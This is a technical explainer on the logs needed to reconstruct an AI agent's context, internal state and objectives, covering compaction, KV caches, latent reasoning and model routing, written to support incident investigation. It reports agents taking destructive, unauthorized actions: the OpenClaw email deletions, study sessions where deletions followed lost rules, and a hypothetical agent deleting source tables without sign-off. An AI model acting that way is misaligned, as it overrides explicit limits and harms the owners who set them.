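# The logs needed to reconstruct an AI agent's state and the objectives it carried

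## Where an agent's state and objectives are held

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, sort email and operate databases, and some runs last for hours or days. When an agent does something its owner did not want, an investigator has to work out what information the model had at that step and which objectives were shaping its output. An objective here means a goal or constraint that affects what the agent does over many steps, such as "move the tables to the new server" or "ask before deleting anything".

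An agent's state and objectives are spread across the text that the software sends to the model, files, numbers inside the model, and servers belonging to the company that runs the model. A log is sufficient for reconstruction if everything that influenced a step is in the log or can be calculated from it. Whether a log meets this standard depends on how the agent runs.

### One model call and the loop around it

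A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Its weights, often many billions of numbers produced by training, define the model. In one model call, the serving software runs a sequence of tokens through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the response ends. The context is the exact sequence of tokens that the model receives for a call. The context window is the maximum length of the input and output combined.

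The calculation also produces many intermediate numbers. Serving software keeps some of them in the KV (key-value) cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

A model can read or change a database only through a harness, the code around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the earlier input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) counts all the code that runs between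 model calls as part of the harness, including the code that assembles the input, shortens the history and manages memory.

The harness controls only part of the context. Codex sends OpenAI a list of items, and OpenAI's server arranges them into the sequence the model receives, with a system message whose content the server controls. The transcript, the application's stored record of the run, can therefore include everything visible to the customer and still differ from the context.

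### What carries over from one call to the next

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so a call leaves no trace in the model. A later call can depend on an earlier one only through material that someone fed back in or kept on a server. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that the interface is stateless and that developers must send the full conversation every time. Developers can also insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, and the model continues from them in the same way. An earlier "assistant" message in a context therefore shows an investigator what the model received, but not necessarily what it produced.

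Providers also offer to store the conversation history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a conversation object that stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs and that a developer can reuse across sessions. OpenAI also saves individual responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores a conversation, which expires five minutes after the last request and is deleted within an hour of its last use. These services mainly change who holds the record rather than what the model does. A developer who sends OpenAI only the newest message and an identifier still pays for all the earlier tokens as input, but the developer's own request log may contain little more than that message and identifier. Codex instead re-sends everything, partly to support customers with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

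An agent's history grows with every tool call and eventually approaches the limit of the context window. The harness usually responds with compaction, replacing older parts of the context with a shorter version, most often a summary that the model writes. Agent software usually triggers compaction when the context fills 90 to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

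*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary agent as one that resets when a task ends and discards what it gathered. An agent that works across sessions needs a memory store, made up of files or database entries that it writes in one session and reads in later ones. The paper extends persistent state beyond memories to include lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials and outstanding commitments, any of which can authorize a later action.

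### A database migration

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer database to a new server over three sessions. At the start of the first, an engineer types the request and adds that the agent must not delete the source tables until Marta Keller, who is responsible for the data, confirms that the copy is good. The agent writes a plan file and copies the table definitions. In the second session it copies the rows. The output of the copying commands fills the context window, the harness compacts the context into a summary, and the agent saves a note to its memory store. For the third session, the harness assembles a new context from standing instructions, the saved note and the latest summary. The agent compares row counts, finds they match, and deletes the source tables, although Keller has not confirmed the copy.

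The investigator needs to establish whether the engineer's condition was in the model's context when it issued the delete command, and in what wording. The condition may have been missing, or it may have been shortened to something like "delete source tables after verification", which a matching row count would seem to satisfy. Either case points to the harness and its summaries. If the context contained the engineer's full sentence and the model issued the command anyway, that is a reason to distrust the model with this kind of work.

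Something close to this happened on February 23, 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real inbox and asked it to suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting anyway. In a post that the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue wrote that the large inbox had triggered compaction and that the agent "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same explanation and attributes it to Yue.

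Other details of the case fit that explanation less well. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier gone through the agent's files to remove instructions to "be proactive" and thought some might have remained. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). That reply is poor evidence that the rule was in the context when the deletions began, because the question itself put the rule in the context. The tokens the model received before the first deletion would show whether the rule was there at that point.

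Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent an inbox and the same kind of rule, compacted its context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message that told it to continue without authorizing any deletion. Across 100 sessions, no agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, and in 2 of the 25 where it had kept it. When the researchers restated the rule immediately after compaction, 13 of 100 sessions still had deletions. A lost instruction is therefore the most likely explanation in a case like this, but an investigator cannot assume it.

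### The places an objective can sit

In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) observes that conventional agent software keeps the objective in a prompt, the rules in code or a system message, the record of events in a transcript, and a lossy version of everything in a memory store. There are eight places to check when reconstructing an agent's state and objectives.

| Place | Form | What it might hold in the database example |
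|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Text | A company rule about destructive commands |
| User request | Text | The engineer's sentence about Keller |
| Plan file | Text | A step "remove source tables", with or without its condition |
| Memory entry | Text | The note from the second session |
| Compacted summary | Usually text, sometimes encrypted | A short account of the copying so far |
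| Hidden reasoning | Tokens, which the provider may withhold or encrypt | The model's working before the delete command |
| KV cache | Numbers that the weights compute from tokens | Intermediate results for the third session's context |
| Weights | Numbers from training | A general caution about deleting data, or a habit of tidying up |

Text in a file affects a step only if the harness or a tool call has brought it into the context. The plan file could contain Keller's full name and still have no effect on a third session if nothing loaded the file in that session. An investigator therefore needs evidence that the file was loaded as well as a copy of it.

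Where a rule is held also affects whether the agent still follows it after compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) placed identical rules in different parts of an agent's input, compacted the history, and then asked for something the rules prohibited. Rules in the system message remained as effective as before because the harness did not compact that message. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry, and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The test covered three models and five tasks, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the figures probably overstate the loss under a harness that writes longer ones. In the database example, the engineer typed the condition as a user instruction, where Chen found the largest rise in violations.

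Compaction also tends to preserve the goal better than the limits on it. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions and used a language model to check which of the users' instructions survived the next summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. They attribute the difference to the fact that an agent can recover the goal from its own files, while a prohibition often exists only in the context. In the migration, an agent could infer the job from the half-copied tables on the new server, but it would find no mention of Keller on either server.

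Hidden reasoning is harder to classify. Many models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and these can contain intentions that appear nowhere else. The model produces them as text, but a provider may return them only as an encrypted block that the customer can store and send back but not read.

The weights and the KV cache are not text. Weights can carry an objective that nobody wrote down for the run. Chen compared company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, with general safety norms that models often follow without instruction. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the company rules but only 6 for the general norms, presumably because training had already put something like those norms into the weights. Violations still rose by 14 points on one of the general-norm tasks, which involved dropping data from a production database. Trained caution might therefore have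 given the company's source tables some protection, but it could not have supplied the requirement to wait for Keller.

The KV cache normally holds no information beyond the tokens it was computed from, but Zhang and Yang (2026) found an exception in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. In their tests, an application rejected part of a run and removed it from the transcript, while the serving session kept its cache. Across seven models with public weights, the leftover cache entries changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was absent from the request in all 63. The problem requires a session that keeps its cache after such a rollback, and does not affect caches that match on the exact tokens of each new request. Zhang and Yang could not check the hidden caches of commercial providers.

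### Playback, recomputation and regeneration

Engineers use the word "replay" for several operations that answer different questions about a past run.

Playback runs the harness again with recorded model and tool outputs in place of live ones. It shows which files the harness loaded at the start of the third session, what it sent to the model, and which command it executed. Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, stores each model response under a fingerprint of the full request and looks it up during playback, so it makes no new model calls. A strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the record. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) adds the option of serving some steps from the record while running others live with new code. The company could use that to test whether a new approval check would have blocked the recorded delete command. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out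 that live steps may lead to a tool call that the original agent never made, for which the record contains no response. Playback also cannot explain why the model produced its outputs, because it only reuses the recorded ones.

Recomputation runs the original weights over the recorded tokens to recover what was active inside the model at a given step. This works because the weights and tokens together determine that activity, apart from small numerical differences. If the weights are private, only the provider can do this. Zhang and Yang used recomputation as a repair by rebuilding the cache from the committed transcript, and the effect disappeared in every case. The same method could mislead an investigator, because recomputing from that transcript would have produced a clean internal state, while the state that drove the original decision still contained the deleted material.

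Regeneration samples the model's outputs again, aiming to get the same ones, to test whether the run can be reproduced. *Replayable Financial Agents* cautions that reusing the seed, the number that fixes a random generator's sequence of draws, does not guarantee an exact repeat on a remote service or a local machine. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that hosted models vary even at the setting that removes deliberate randomness, so it measures how often the agent's actions match rather than guaranteeing a match. A model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed seed, did repeat exactly. Hosted models also change over time, so *NovaFabric* (2026) calls re-running a prompt a month later "a new experiment". If the company ran the third session again and the agent waited for Keller, the original log could still be accurate and complete, because a fresh draw from the same context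 can end differently.

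## Recomputing a model's internal state from recorded tokens

The investigator of the database migration may want the numbers that were active inside the model when it issued the delete command. Nobody is likely to have saved them, because serving software reuses the memory that held a KV cache soon after the call ends. For most language models, though, the investigator can recompute them from the recorded tokens without the seed, although this method can fail.

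### From tokens to the KV cache

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first looks up each token's number in a table of learned vectors, so every position begins with a vector that depends only on its token. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by fixed weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for every position. It then compares each position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and uses the results to set how much of each value to mix in. After one more fixed calculation, the layer passes a new vector for each position to the next layer.

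If the vectors entering a layer depend only on the weights and the tokens, then so do its keys, its values and the vectors it passes on. The vectors entering the first layer meet that condition, so every later layer meets it too. The KV cache is the collection of keys and values from all the layers. After t tokens it is therefore

Cₜ = F(W; x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

where W stands for the weights and F for the fixed procedure just described. Random numbers and earlier calls do not appear in the formula.

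In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out this derivation in full and tested it on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They had each model generate 30 tokens with a cache, then 30 without one, feeding in the whole sequence at every step. They always took the most probable token, and all 30 tokens matched in all six models. They also ran a small model on a question about the capital of Australia and another about the language of France, then replaced the internal vectors at one layer of the second run with those from the first. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as in the first run. The models were small and the outputs short, but the derivation does not depend on size.

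Commercial serving relies on the same result. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, divides the cache into blocks and gives each block an identifier calculated from its own tokens and all the tokens before it. When a new request begins with the same tokens, vLLM reuses the stored block instead of computing it again. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that this does not change the model's outputs, and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose services use the technique. This reuse would give wrong answers if the cache depended on something the identifier left out.

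### Why the seed adds nothing once the tokens are on record

Serving software usually picks tokens with some randomness, but a log of the tokens need not also contain the random draws. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that after the row counts match in the third session, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that begins a message to Keller and 0.4 to a token that begins the delete command. The software draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks the message token if the number is below 0.6 and the command token otherwise.

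Draws of 0.83 and 0.97 both pick the command. In either case, the software appends the same token number to the sequence and runs the next step on it. The draw has no other effect, so the model's state is identical from then on, and a log that includes the chosen token includes everything the draw contributed.

The seed is therefore unnecessary for recovering a run's state if the log contains every token. It is still useful for regenerating missing output tokens or checking whether the sampler would have picked the token in the log.

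Recomputation also gives the probabilities of the tokens that the software did not pick, which are in neither the transcript nor the seed. In this example, the investigator would learn that the model was more likely to write to Keller than to delete the tables. The investigator could not learn this from the transcript, which would be the same if the delete command had a probability of 0.999. To get the probabilities that the sampler used, the investigator also needs the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favors the most likely tokens.

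### Recurrent layers

Some current models do not rely entirely on a growing cache. A recurrent layer keeps a block of numbers of fixed size and updates it at every token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the state after token t, and f is a fixed function that the weights define. The state after one token is f(h₀, x₁), and the state after two is f(f(h₀, x₁), x₂), so the starting state and the inputs determine every later state. A deeper layer's input is the output of the layer below, which the tokens also determine. The starting state h₀ is usually a constant, such as all zeros. A log has to record it only if the software started from something else, such as a state saved from an earlier session.

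This case matters for models in use now. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models as having a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, and one full-attention layer.

Recurrent layers make saved snapshots less useful. New tokens only add entries to a transformer's cache, so a complete cache after 50,000 tokens still contains the cache from after 10,000. A recurrent layer overwrites its state, so an investigator generally can't recover an earlier state from a later one. With the recorded tokens, the investigator can rerun the model and stop at any point.

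### What the record has to contain

The formula holds only for the weights used in the original run, including any adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for one customer or task). vLLM therefore includes the adapter's identity in its block identifiers.

It also includes a fingerprint of any image in the prompt. The software that prepares a prompt replaces each image with placeholder tokens and later swaps in vectors computed from the image. The placeholder numbers are the same for every image, so the log must also include the image itself. Otherwise, if an agent works from screenshots, its token log would look the same whether the screen showed an approval from Keller or an empty inbox.

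The investigator also has to apply the same procedure F, including details that differ between models. Gemma 3-4B, one of the models that Qasim and colleagues tested, uses sliding windows in 29 of its 34 layers, so those layers use only a limited stretch of preceding text. The tokens still determined the model's state, but code that ignored these windows rebuilt the wrong keys and values, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing.

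Different token sequences can produce the same text, so stored text doesn't always show which tokens a model generated. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model might generate as "H" plus "AVING" and which software might later encode as "HAV" plus "ING". In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how often this happens. They took four models' answers to arithmetic and mathematics problems, decoded them to text and encoded them again. Up to 5.2% of the answers changed, but at most 0.08% of the tokens did. At a rate of 0.08%, a context of 100,000 tokens could contain 80 wrong ones.

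The effect of 80 wrong tokens is hard to estimate. *T1* (2026), which describes a system for training agents that work in a terminal, points out that a single different token changes the calculation at its own position and at every later one. Dong and Qin found that splitting about one token in 25 moved a training update roughly half as far as switching to different data did. Ordinary re-encoding changes a much smaller share of tokens, though, and their result concerns training rather than an agent's decisions. Most recomputations from text would probably be nearly right, but an investigator could not identify the exceptions.

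Agent harnesses introduce more differences between calls. Besides re-encoding, *T1* lists templates that remove earlier reasoning from the history and tool calls whose spacing changes when software parses and rewrites them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traces a failure in which one wrongly generated token caused the server to parse a nonexistent tool name. The server rebuilds the prompt from structured messages at every turn, so it cannot restore the original tokens. For instance, a control marker that has leaked into the text returns in the next call as several ordinary tokens instead of the single reserved one.

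A log should keep two lists for every call: the tokens the model received and the tokens it generated. Joining the outputs of successive calls can give the wrong context for later calls, because the model may have received a re-encoded or shortened version of what it wrote. Re-encoding the final transcript can also give the wrong state for earlier calls. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has had an option to return both lists with each response. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that stores both, along with the probability of each output token and a record of which parts of the network handled it. Developers built these features for training, where a mismatch makes the model learn from a sequence it never produced, but an investigator needs the same data to reconstruct the model's state.

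The list of generated tokens must include hidden reasoning. If the model wrote 3,000 reasoning tokens before the delete command, the cache at that moment held keys and values for all of them. A customer who has the reasoning only as an encrypted block can recompute the state only up to where the reasoning began.

Even with a complete record, the recomputed numbers match the originals only up to rounding error. The differences are usually small, but Yao, Liu and colleagues found that when two programs ran the same weights, one sometimes gave a token a probability of about 1 while the other gave it about 0.

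### Storing the tokens or storing the cache

A company could avoid recomputation by saving the cache itself, but the cost is very high. Take Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Its developers' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives it 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values. According to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), each key and each value consists of 128 numbers. Every token therefore adds

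2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers

to the cache, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. At two bytes per number, that is 147,456 bytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens produces a cache of about 14.7 GB, nearly as much as the 16.4 GB that the model's weights take up at the same precision. The token numbers for that context, at four bytes each, take up 0.4 MB. The cache is almost 37,000 times larger.

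A provider that handled a million such contexts a day would need 14.7 million GB to store each day's caches and 400 GB to store the tokens. Models with recurrent layers have smaller caches, because only their attention layers add entries as the text grows, but the tokens still take up far less space.

Storing the full list of received tokens for every call is practical, even though most of each list repeats the one before. An agent that made 200 calls with an average context of 50,000 tokens would generate 40 MB of token IDs. A harness could avoid storing most of that by recording only the changes between calls and exactly where each one occurs.

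Recomputation does not take long either. Zhang and Yang timed a serving program rebuilding a cache of up to 960 tokens and extrapolated that a session of 128,000 tokens would take 1.6 seconds. They consider this a lower bound because the time per token rises with length. Even if it took many times longer, the delay would be acceptable for any step worth examining.

### Models that feed vectors back to themselves

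In the cases described so far, each step ends with the software picking a token, which is a whole number that a log can hold exactly. Some experimental models skip that and reason in vectors, which is called latent reasoning. It is best known from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), which introduced a method called Coconut. A Coconut model can switch into a latent mode, in which it uses the last vector it computed directly as the next input instead of turning it into token probabilities. After several of these steps, it switches back and writes its answer in words. A transcript of the run contains the question and the answer but no text for the latent steps.

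*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes latent chain-of-thought as hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁), which is the recurrent formula without a new token at each step. Such a process can be easy to recompute even if a reader can't interpret it. *LEPO* (2026) notes that existing methods of this kind are deterministic, so the tokens before the latent steps, the weights and the number of steps are enough to recover every vector.

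Researchers now see this determinism as a weakness, because a model that always reasons the same way cannot try different routes to a solution. Several methods from 2026 add noise. *LEPO* uses one common approach, which *DLaR* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refines. At each latent step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each probability and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then feeds the model the weighted average of all the tokens' vectors.

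The argument about the seed fails for noisy latent reasoning. When the software chose between the message and the delete command, draws of 0.83 and 0.97 led to the same choice, which the log recorded. In noisy latent reasoning, changing any of the random numbers changes the vector that goes into the next step, and no token records that vector. The log therefore has to keep the vectors, the noise or the seed that generated the noise.

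The vectors are probably the best thing to record. In a model as wide as Qwen3-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes, so a thousand latent steps would need about 8 MB. The noise would usually take more space because it has one random number for each token in the vocabulary. A seed is tiny, but it is useful only if everything that turned it into noise can be reproduced. In the method of Luo and colleagues, the strength of the noise changes at each step with the model's confidence. *GTS* (2026) uses a separately trained component to decide what noise to draw, so that component's weights would have to be recorded too. Rounding is also a greater concern with vectors than with tokens. A recorded token gives the recomputation exactly the right input at every step, whereas an error in a vector carries into the next step and can grow.

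Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, write ordinary tokens but run the same block of layers several times before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters. The model starts its loop from a random state at every generation step and then repeatedly combines that state with the input tokens, so the tokens do not strictly determine its internal state. In practice they may come close to determining it, because the model followed similar paths when the researchers restarted the loop from several different random states. The paper shows this for selected examples, so it does not guarantee that recomputation would reproduce a decision between two nearly equal options.

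The log also needs the number of passes through the loop if that number can vary. Geiping and colleagues tried stopping the loop early once further passes barely changed the prediction. In another variant, they started each token's loop from the final state of the previous token's loop. Each token's latent state then depends on those of all earlier tokens, but the first random state, the tokens and the pass counts would still determine them all.

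The design can work without randomness. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model whose loop starts from the token vectors and runs a set number of times. Its weights and the tokens therefore determine its state, as in an ordinary transformer.

*LoopCoder-v2* has also come closest of these models to working as an agent. With two loops it solved 64.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 43.0% for a version without looping. With three loops the score fell to 27.6%. No latent-reasoning or looped model appears to be deployed as an agent, although companies do not publish the designs of their leading models. The methods that add noise are further from deployment. Luo and colleagues tested theirs mainly on mathematics problems, with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning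 for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) reports that latent reasoning still did worse than written reasoning in mathematics.

An investigator who recovered the vectors and found something resembling an objective in one would still have to show that it affected what the model did. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested a chess model that had learned to reason in latent steps. It replaced the model's vectors with a single fixed vector, random noise or zeros, and found no evidence that the model had relied on what the original vectors contained.

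### A cache left over from an abandoned branch

The hardest condition on the record to verify is that no state came from outside it. Zhang and Yang gave the clearest demonstration of what can go wrong, in an experiment where a serving session kept its cache after the application had rejected part of a run.

Zhang and Yang's agent had to send a document to a recipient named in its instructions, but the part of the run that the application later rejected named a different recipient. For the final decision, they gave the model the same new tokens twice, continuing the session once from the leftover cache and once from a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. They ran each of seven models through nine versions of the test, varying where the rejected text had come from and how strongly it was worded. The software always took the most probable token, so the outcomes did not depend on chance.

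The 25 cases, out of 63, in which the leftover cache switched the decision to the rejected recipient were spread very unevenly across the models:

| Model | Parameters | Decisions changed, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 billion | 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 8 billion | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0 |
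| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | 0 |

Model size does not explain the pattern. Two models with 8 billion parameters gave quite different results, and an eighth model with 30 billion, which Zhang and Yang tested separately, changed its decision in all nine cases. The three models that never changed their decision also had the rejected material in their caches, so a log of the cleaned transcript would have matched their decisions but described their internal state incorrectly.

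The leftover cache changed the models' decisions because of what the deleted text had said, not because the cache was longer than the rebuilt one or had shifted positions. Zhang and Yang tested this by overwriting only the tokens that named the other recipient with the same number of neutral tokens, and none of the 25 changed decisions persisted. The effect also did not depend on always taking the most probable token. With moderate randomness for Phi-3.5-mini, the leftover cache changed 178 of 180 samples, and the rebuilt cache changed none.

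These results fit the formula Cₜ = F(W; x₁, …, xₜ). The leftover cache was still a function of weights and tokens, but those tokens included the rejected part, which was no longer in the transcript. Zhang and Yang ran a further condition that supports this reading. They put the rejected text back into the prompt and computed everything from the beginning, and the model's decision matched the one it had made with the leftover cache in all 63 cases. An investigator could have recovered the true state from a log that kept the rejected tokens and noted that the session's cache had persisted after the rollback.

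In the migration, a colleague might have rehearsed the third session by typing that Keller had confirmed the copy. If the harness then rolled back the message but the session kept its cache, the model would have continued with the confirmation still in its state. The transcript would not include the confirmation, so recomputing from it would produce a state in which the engineer's condition was unmet. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the rule.

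How often this could happen depends on the serving software. Zhang and Yang reviewed the public documentation of several widely used programs. vLLM and SGLang, which many large services use, avoid the problem by matching cache blocks to each request's tokens. However, the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library describes keeping one session's cache and adding only the newest tokens as a way to speed up multi-turn conversations, and developers can build this into their own agents.

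Stored probabilities would give an investigator some chance of noticing the problem. If the provider kept the probability of each output token, as *Miles v0.1* does, recomputing from the right tokens should give similar values throughout. A consistent mismatch that began right after a rollback would suggest that the model was using something outside the transcript. A mismatch on a single token would mean little, because Yao and colleagues found that programs running identical weights can give different results.

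## Identifying the weights and serving software that ran

To recompute the migration agent's state, the investigator needs the original weights as well as the tokens. The company's log probably has only a model name, such as gemini-flash-latest or claude-sonnet-4-6. Some names refer to different weights at different times. Even a name that always refers to the same weights doesn't identify the software that ran them.

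### What a model name leaves out

An alias is a name that the provider redirects when it releases a newer model. On May 19, 2026, Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). If the company's agent had used that alias for its second session on May 18 and its third on May 20, two different models would have worked on the migration under one name.

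A snapshot name refers to one fixed set of weights. Anthropic used to put a date in these names, so claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 was a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest one. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company moved its aliases "typically within a week" of a release, so an investigator can't infer exactly when an alias switched from the release date. Anthropic dropped the date with its 4.6 generation. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot, and Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind it. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these can slightly change a model's behavior.

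An open model's name identifies the weights less precisely, because anyone can download them and serve an altered version. Many hosts use quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits to save memory and money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to agents. When the developer of Kimi K2 compared vendors' tool calls with those of its own reference version, some vendors' calls were only 61 to 72% similar.

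An adapter can change a model's behavior while the log still shows the base model's name. Developers can also change the tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers, or the chat template, which arranges messages into one sequence. These changes matter mainly when the log stores text instead of tokens.

A company that kept training its model on live use might deploy new weights several times a day. Its log would need to identify which checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) handled each call, and the company would have to keep every checkpoint. Saving four full copies a day of a model the size of Qwen3-8B would take about 24,000 GB of storage a year. That is affordable for a small model, and it would cost much less if the training changed only an adapter.

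### What to record

A company that runs its own model can identify it exactly by recording a hash of each of the model's files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash. The company must also keep the files, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't be used to recreate it.

The record should also include the software and hardware. According to *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a model's arithmetic changes slightly with the type of GPU, the version of Nvidia's CUDA software, the code that computes attention, and the way the work is split across GPUs. The choice of serving program can have a larger effect. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the largest deviations were about as large as those from storing the KV cache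 in 8 bits. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) also compares serving programs and finds the token where their outputs begin to differ.

| Item | Company running its own model | Customer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every file, and the files | Model name requested and model name returned |
| Adapter | Hash and file | Name of the fine-tuned model |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Hashes and files | Usually nothing |
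| Numerical precision | Format of the weights, calculations and KV cache | Usually nothing |
| Serving software | Exact version and launch options | At most a label for the configuration |
| Hardware | GPU type, number of GPUs and driver versions | Platform used and time of the call |
| Sampling | All settings and the seed | Any settings the provider lets the customer choose |

A customer should keep the whole response, including its identifier, not just the text. OpenAI documents a response field called system_fingerprint, which labels the configuration that ran the model, but cautions that outputs can differ even when the label, the seed and the request all match. Customers have also lost some control over sampling, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026. Customers can't get a hash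 of the weights, so they have to trust the provider's account of which weights a name referred to.

### When a different model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests about subjects such as offensive cybersecurity and biology. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reported at launch that Anthropic could pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it did this in under 5% of sessions and told users when it happened.

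Anthropic still does this, with some changes. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps, including the coding agent Claude Code. Flagged biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 or 5.1 currently go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. Developers who call the models directly get a refusal instead, unless they have opted into fallback.

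The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Suppose the company had set up its agent to use Fable 5 with fallback on, and one of the customer tables contained a security team's notes on malware. Those notes could have triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, which could then have issued the delete command even though the company's settings listed Fable 5.

The response does disclose the switch to developers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes three signs of it: a field naming the model that produced the message, a block marking the point where one model took over from another, and a list of every attempt in the usage data. A harness that saves only the text and the model it requested would lose all three. There are also cases where saving just one of them is not enough:

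- When a response arrives as a stream and the first model stops partway, the opening event has already named that model. The fallback model writes the rest, so a single message can contain text from both.
- For about an hour after a switch, later turns can go straight to the fallback model. These turns have no takeover block, because no model declined them.
- Without streaming, Anthropic leaves the first model's partial output out of the response. The customer can see how many tokens it contained but not what they were.

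A switch can also change the context. A fallback model that takes over partway through a stream receives the text of the partial output but not its other contents. Anthropic drops Fable 5.1's hidden reasoning from the history when the fallback model cannot read it. To recompute the delete command in this example, the investigator would need both Opus 4.8's weights and the context it received.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The independent evaluators found that the system had switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the response. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, now logs both the requested model and the model that answered.

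### Serving faults under an unchanged name

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's responses worse while its model names stayed the same. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problems to Anthropic's infrastructure, which ran Claude on several kinds of hardware. One bug, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Karvonen and colleagues describe another fault that kept the software from picking the most likely tokens. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code.

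This sampling fault could mislead an investigator who had the right weights and every token. In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.6 to a message to Keller and 0.4 to the delete command. Software that could not pick the most likely token would have picked the command every time. Recomputation would still recover the model's internal state, but the investigator would probably conclude that the command had come up by chance, when the software had ruled out the message.

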